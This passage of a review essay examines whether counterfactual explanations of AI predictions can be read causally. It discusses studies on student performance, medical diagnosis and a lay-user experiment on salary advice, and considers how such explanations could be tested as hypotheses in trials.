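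Smith (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Recommendations for Personalized Student Learning*, uses the PC algorithm instead of counterfactual explanations. The algorithm infers a causal graph by testing which variables are independent of each other. Smith applied it to the records of 878 engineering students, which contain 39 features and a final mark in mechanics. The first graph had arrows from the final mark to a maths test earlier in the semester and to high school maths grades. Since the final mark cannot affect earlier results, Smith ruled out all arrows leading away from it and ran the algorithm again. The new graph shows three direct causes of the final mark: the two maths results and an earlier mechanics test.

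Smith concludes that students can improve their mechanics marks by improving their earlier grades in mechanics and maths, but also suggests that mathematical ability lies behind both the earlier mechanics grades and the final one. These two readings conflict. Ability is not in the data, and the PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. If ability produces all the grades, the arrows between them may not represent any effect, and an examiner who added ten marks to the earlier test would not change the final result. The advice also comes too late, because high school and the earlier tests are over by the time a student needs it. Smith writes that when a cause is in the past, students need a related factor that can still change, and that implementing and validating the recommendations remains a major challenge.

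(The paper also warns against giving simulated variables the same noise, the flaw behind the conflicts for the chain in Smith's test of DiCE.)

In *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Cohausz (2022) builds on a predictive model in three steps. The analyst first uses LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter to a prediction, and then finds the smallest change that would flip that prediction. In the third step, the analyst investigates causes by reading the relevant social science, drawing a causal graph and fitting a regression based on it. Cohausz separates explaining the model from interpreting the world through the model, and assigns explanation methods only to the first task.

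An example shows why Cohausz wants the third step. A model predicts that Bob will drop out of a course he is taking alongside three others. Two of the others, C2 and C3, teach him useful things but add to his workload. The third, C4, only adds to his workload. A counterfactual explanation might suggest giving up C2, even though C4 would be the better one to drop.

Suppose each extra course lowers Bob's chance of finishing by 20 points through workload, and C2 and C3 each add back 10 points through what they teach. His chance is 45%, and the model predicts that he will finish if it is at least 50%. Dropping C2 takes him to 55%, and dropping C4 takes him to 65%. If nothing else influences which courses students choose, a good model will get both figures right. The advice to drop C2 is then causally correct, but dropping C4 would help more. Comparing the sizes of the changes would reveal this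 without a causal graph, and Cohausz already prefers the larger change in the second step when several are possible. The graph is more useful when a hidden factor influences which courses students choose, but only if the analyst has thought of that factor.

Cohausz tested the steps on artificial data with 26 features and found that the regression recovered most of the effects. But Cohausz used knowledge of how the data had been made to write the regression formula, and acknowledges that the test is therefore uninformative about the third step.

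The real data cover 1,738 registrations for a first-year computer science course at the University of Mannheim. The exam date was one of the strongest features. Students who planned to sit the exam two months after the lectures, instead of straight away, dropped out more often. Cohausz theorizes that they pay less attention during the lectures and forget more afterwards, and recommends steering students away from the later date. But students who already doubt they will cope may prefer the later date. The regression would then show the same association, and moving those students to the earlier exam could make things worse. Analysts who follow the procedure also enter mediators into the regression, which removes whatever part of an effect passes through them.

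Cohausz notes that the paper does not apply the method in practice, so it cannot show whether its conclusions help students. The other five studies cannot show this either, because all six evaluate their methods on existing or simulated records. None reports giving students the recommendations and measuring their later results.

Experiments with at-risk students are possible. Le and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2025, that combined predictions of student performance with interventions. But such a trial does not necessarily test counterfactual explanations. If a university offers tutoring to every student a model flags, the tutoring may work even if every explanation of the model is misleading, because the prediction only determines who gets the offer.

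### Signs of disease

Medical models often predict an illness from its signs, so a causal reading of their explanations can reverse cause and effect. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several sites. It had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, because pneumonia was more common among the patients there. A counterfactual explanation could remove that machine's traces from an image and change the output to "no pneumonia". This would be a useful discovery about the model, but using a different scanner would not treat a patient's pneumonia.

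Doctors avoid this mistake because they know what scanners do. The explanation contains no warning. If the model had used the level of an obscure protein that only reflected how one laboratory stored its samples, the explanation would have the same form, "with a lower level, the model would have classified you as healthy." A patient would then have no reason to doubt that lowering the protein would help her. The blood pressure drugs with misleading coefficients fall in between, since a doctor would probably notice the problem and a patient might not.

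### Office plants and salaries

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two online experiments with participants in the UK and Ireland to test whether people read counterfactual explanations as causal findings.

The 93 participants in the first experiment had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Some are more likely to result from one, such as renting a penthouse. Others, such as owning an office plant, seem to have nothing to do with it. Tešić and Hahn assigned the participants at random to three groups:

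- The control group heard nothing about AI.
- The prediction group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for every factor, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The first question is about association and the last is about causation. The table gives the p-values for the differences between the groups.

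| Groups compared | Expect higher earners to have it | Recommend it to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Prediction and explanation | 0.36 | below 0.001 |
| Control and explanation | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

Learning about the AI's prediction made people think the factors were better predictors of salary, but did not make them think Tom should act on those factors. Adding the explanations made people more willing to recommend acting on the factors, with no clear further change in how well they thought the factors predicted salary. So the explanations seem to have affected beliefs about causes directly, rather than by making the associations look stronger.

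The effect was small. The difference between groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers (η² = 0.03), and Tešić and Hahn describe the first experiment as underpowered. They found no significant effect for an advanced degree or for working in a particular sector, which people were already willing to recommend. The shift appeared in the other seven factors taken together, where a causal belief is harder to justify.

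It is less certain that the counterfactual form was responsible. The explanation group learned that each factor on its own was enough to change the prediction, while the prediction group did not know how much any factor mattered. A fourth group could have received the same information in a different form, for example "owning an office plant greatly increases the salary that the system predicts". If that group had also recommended office plants, the cause would be the information rather than the counterfactual form. The distinction may not matter much to a bank or a university, since a counterfactual explanation always includes both the information and the form.

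The AI system and its explanations were also fictional, and the participants were advising an imaginary friend on a subject they knew something about. Tešić and Hahn expect an effect at least as large in unfamiliar subjects, because the explanations raised recommendations even for factors that people thought only weakly related to salary. They also suggest that explanations with several changes might have less influence than the single-change explanations they used, but their experiments did not test either prediction.

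### Does a warning help?

The second experiment had 271 participants in six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the first experiment, and the explanations again made people more willing to recommend the factors. The other three also saw a note, first on its own page and again before the questions about the factors. The explanation group's note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated factor need not cause a higher salary, and that the explanations describe correlations too.

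The note lowered the recommendations of people who had read explanations (p = 0.01). Their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. This is encouraging, because a bank could easily attach the note to any explanation.

The note seems to have removed the extra influence of the explanations but not the influence of the prediction. In this experiment, unlike the first, the prediction alone had already made people more willing to recommend the factors, and the note made no significant difference to the prediction group. The detailed comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's preprint indicate that people who had read both the explanations and the note still gave higher recommendations than either control group. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small remaining effect of the explanations.

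The participants read this note minutes before they answered, and they had nothing at stake. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may pay more attention to the sentence that seems to offer a way to get it. If a university sends a student a "plan" that will "recover" her, a note about correlation also contradicts the rest of the message. Tešić and Hahn tested only the added note. They did not try rewording the explanation itself, for instance by making the computer program the subject of the sentence and not suggesting that the student should act.

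People like the more inviting wording, which gives developers a reason to keep it. Kim and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for education partly because earlier studies found that users trust them more than other kinds and find them more satisfying. *Group Counterfactual Explanations* cites an experiment in which 207 people with no knowledge of AI understood a system slightly better, and were more confident, when they saw explanations for whole groups. Trust and satisfaction may make readers more likely to follow the advice, but they are not evidence that it works.

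### Explanations as hypotheses

A more modest use treats each explanation as a suggestion of what might be worth testing. Zhao and Hastie recommended this for partial dependence plots, and Buijsman for equations extracted from neural networks. Cohausz recommends it in education because social scientists tend to examine the causes their theories already mention, whereas a model can search hundreds of features and find one that nobody had considered. The social scientists can then judge whether a causal explanation is plausible. On this view, many of the suggestions can be wrong without doing harm, as long as somebody tests them before they are used in decisions that affect students.

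According to Boge and Mosig, one attraction of counterfactual explanations is that experiments can, at least in theory, test them. A researcher could change a real object in the way the explanation describes and check whether its real class changes too. They add that this is seldom possible in practice. Nobody can produce a patient whose tissue differs in one detail of a scan, and it is generally impossible to alter a single genetic or metabolic factor, or a person's age.

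Boge and Mosig write that if such an experiment succeeded, it would support the model's output. But an unsuccessful one would not count against a diagnostic model. Symptoms were appropriate inputs for the hospital's Covid model, even though hiding them did not cure anyone.

A generator's suggestions also have weaknesses as hypotheses. There are so many that some can appear to work by chance. Cavus and Kuzilek, who count a larger number of counterfactuals as an advantage, produced 369 for 12 students using four generators. If researchers tested 369 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level, about 18 would appear to work. The search can also miss real causes, so a feature's absence from the explanations is no reason to stop investigating it.

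Explanations for groups are easier to test than those for individuals. A university cannot run a trial on one student's personal counterfactual, because she takes the course only once, but it can give 250 of the 499 inactive students the same recommendation and compare them with the rest. It would first have to replace the click totals with an activity students have a reason to do, such as working through the reading list each week, because they might otherwise meet the target just by clicking.

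The comparison group is essential because students flagged as likely to fail may pass anyway. The model in *Group Counterfactual Explanations* flagged 274 of its 688 test students, and 125 of those (46%) passed. If a university gave all 274 useless advice, it could still report that nearly half of them had "recovered". A third group that receives only general encouragement would also help, because contact with the university can change results whatever the advice says. Cohausz warns that a student who learns of a bad prediction may lose motivation, and a friendly message may have the opposite effect.

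A small trial is enough to test a claim of a large effect. Suppose 40% of flagged students would pass without help. If one of Le and colleagues' plans raised the pass rate by 38 percentage points, a trial with about 25 students in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the real effect were 5 points, the trial would need about 1,500 students in each group for the same chance of detecting it. A small trial could quickly rule out the effects the models predict, even if it could not tell a modest benefit from none.

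Even after a successful trial, we would still need to explain why the treatment worked. Boge and Mosig recall that James Lind's eighteenth-century trial gave good evidence that lemons cure scurvy, yet doctors disputed the remedy for more than a century afterwards. Lemon juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C eventually explained these differences. A university that found its weekly reading plan effective in one course would face a similar question about why the plan did or didn't work in another.
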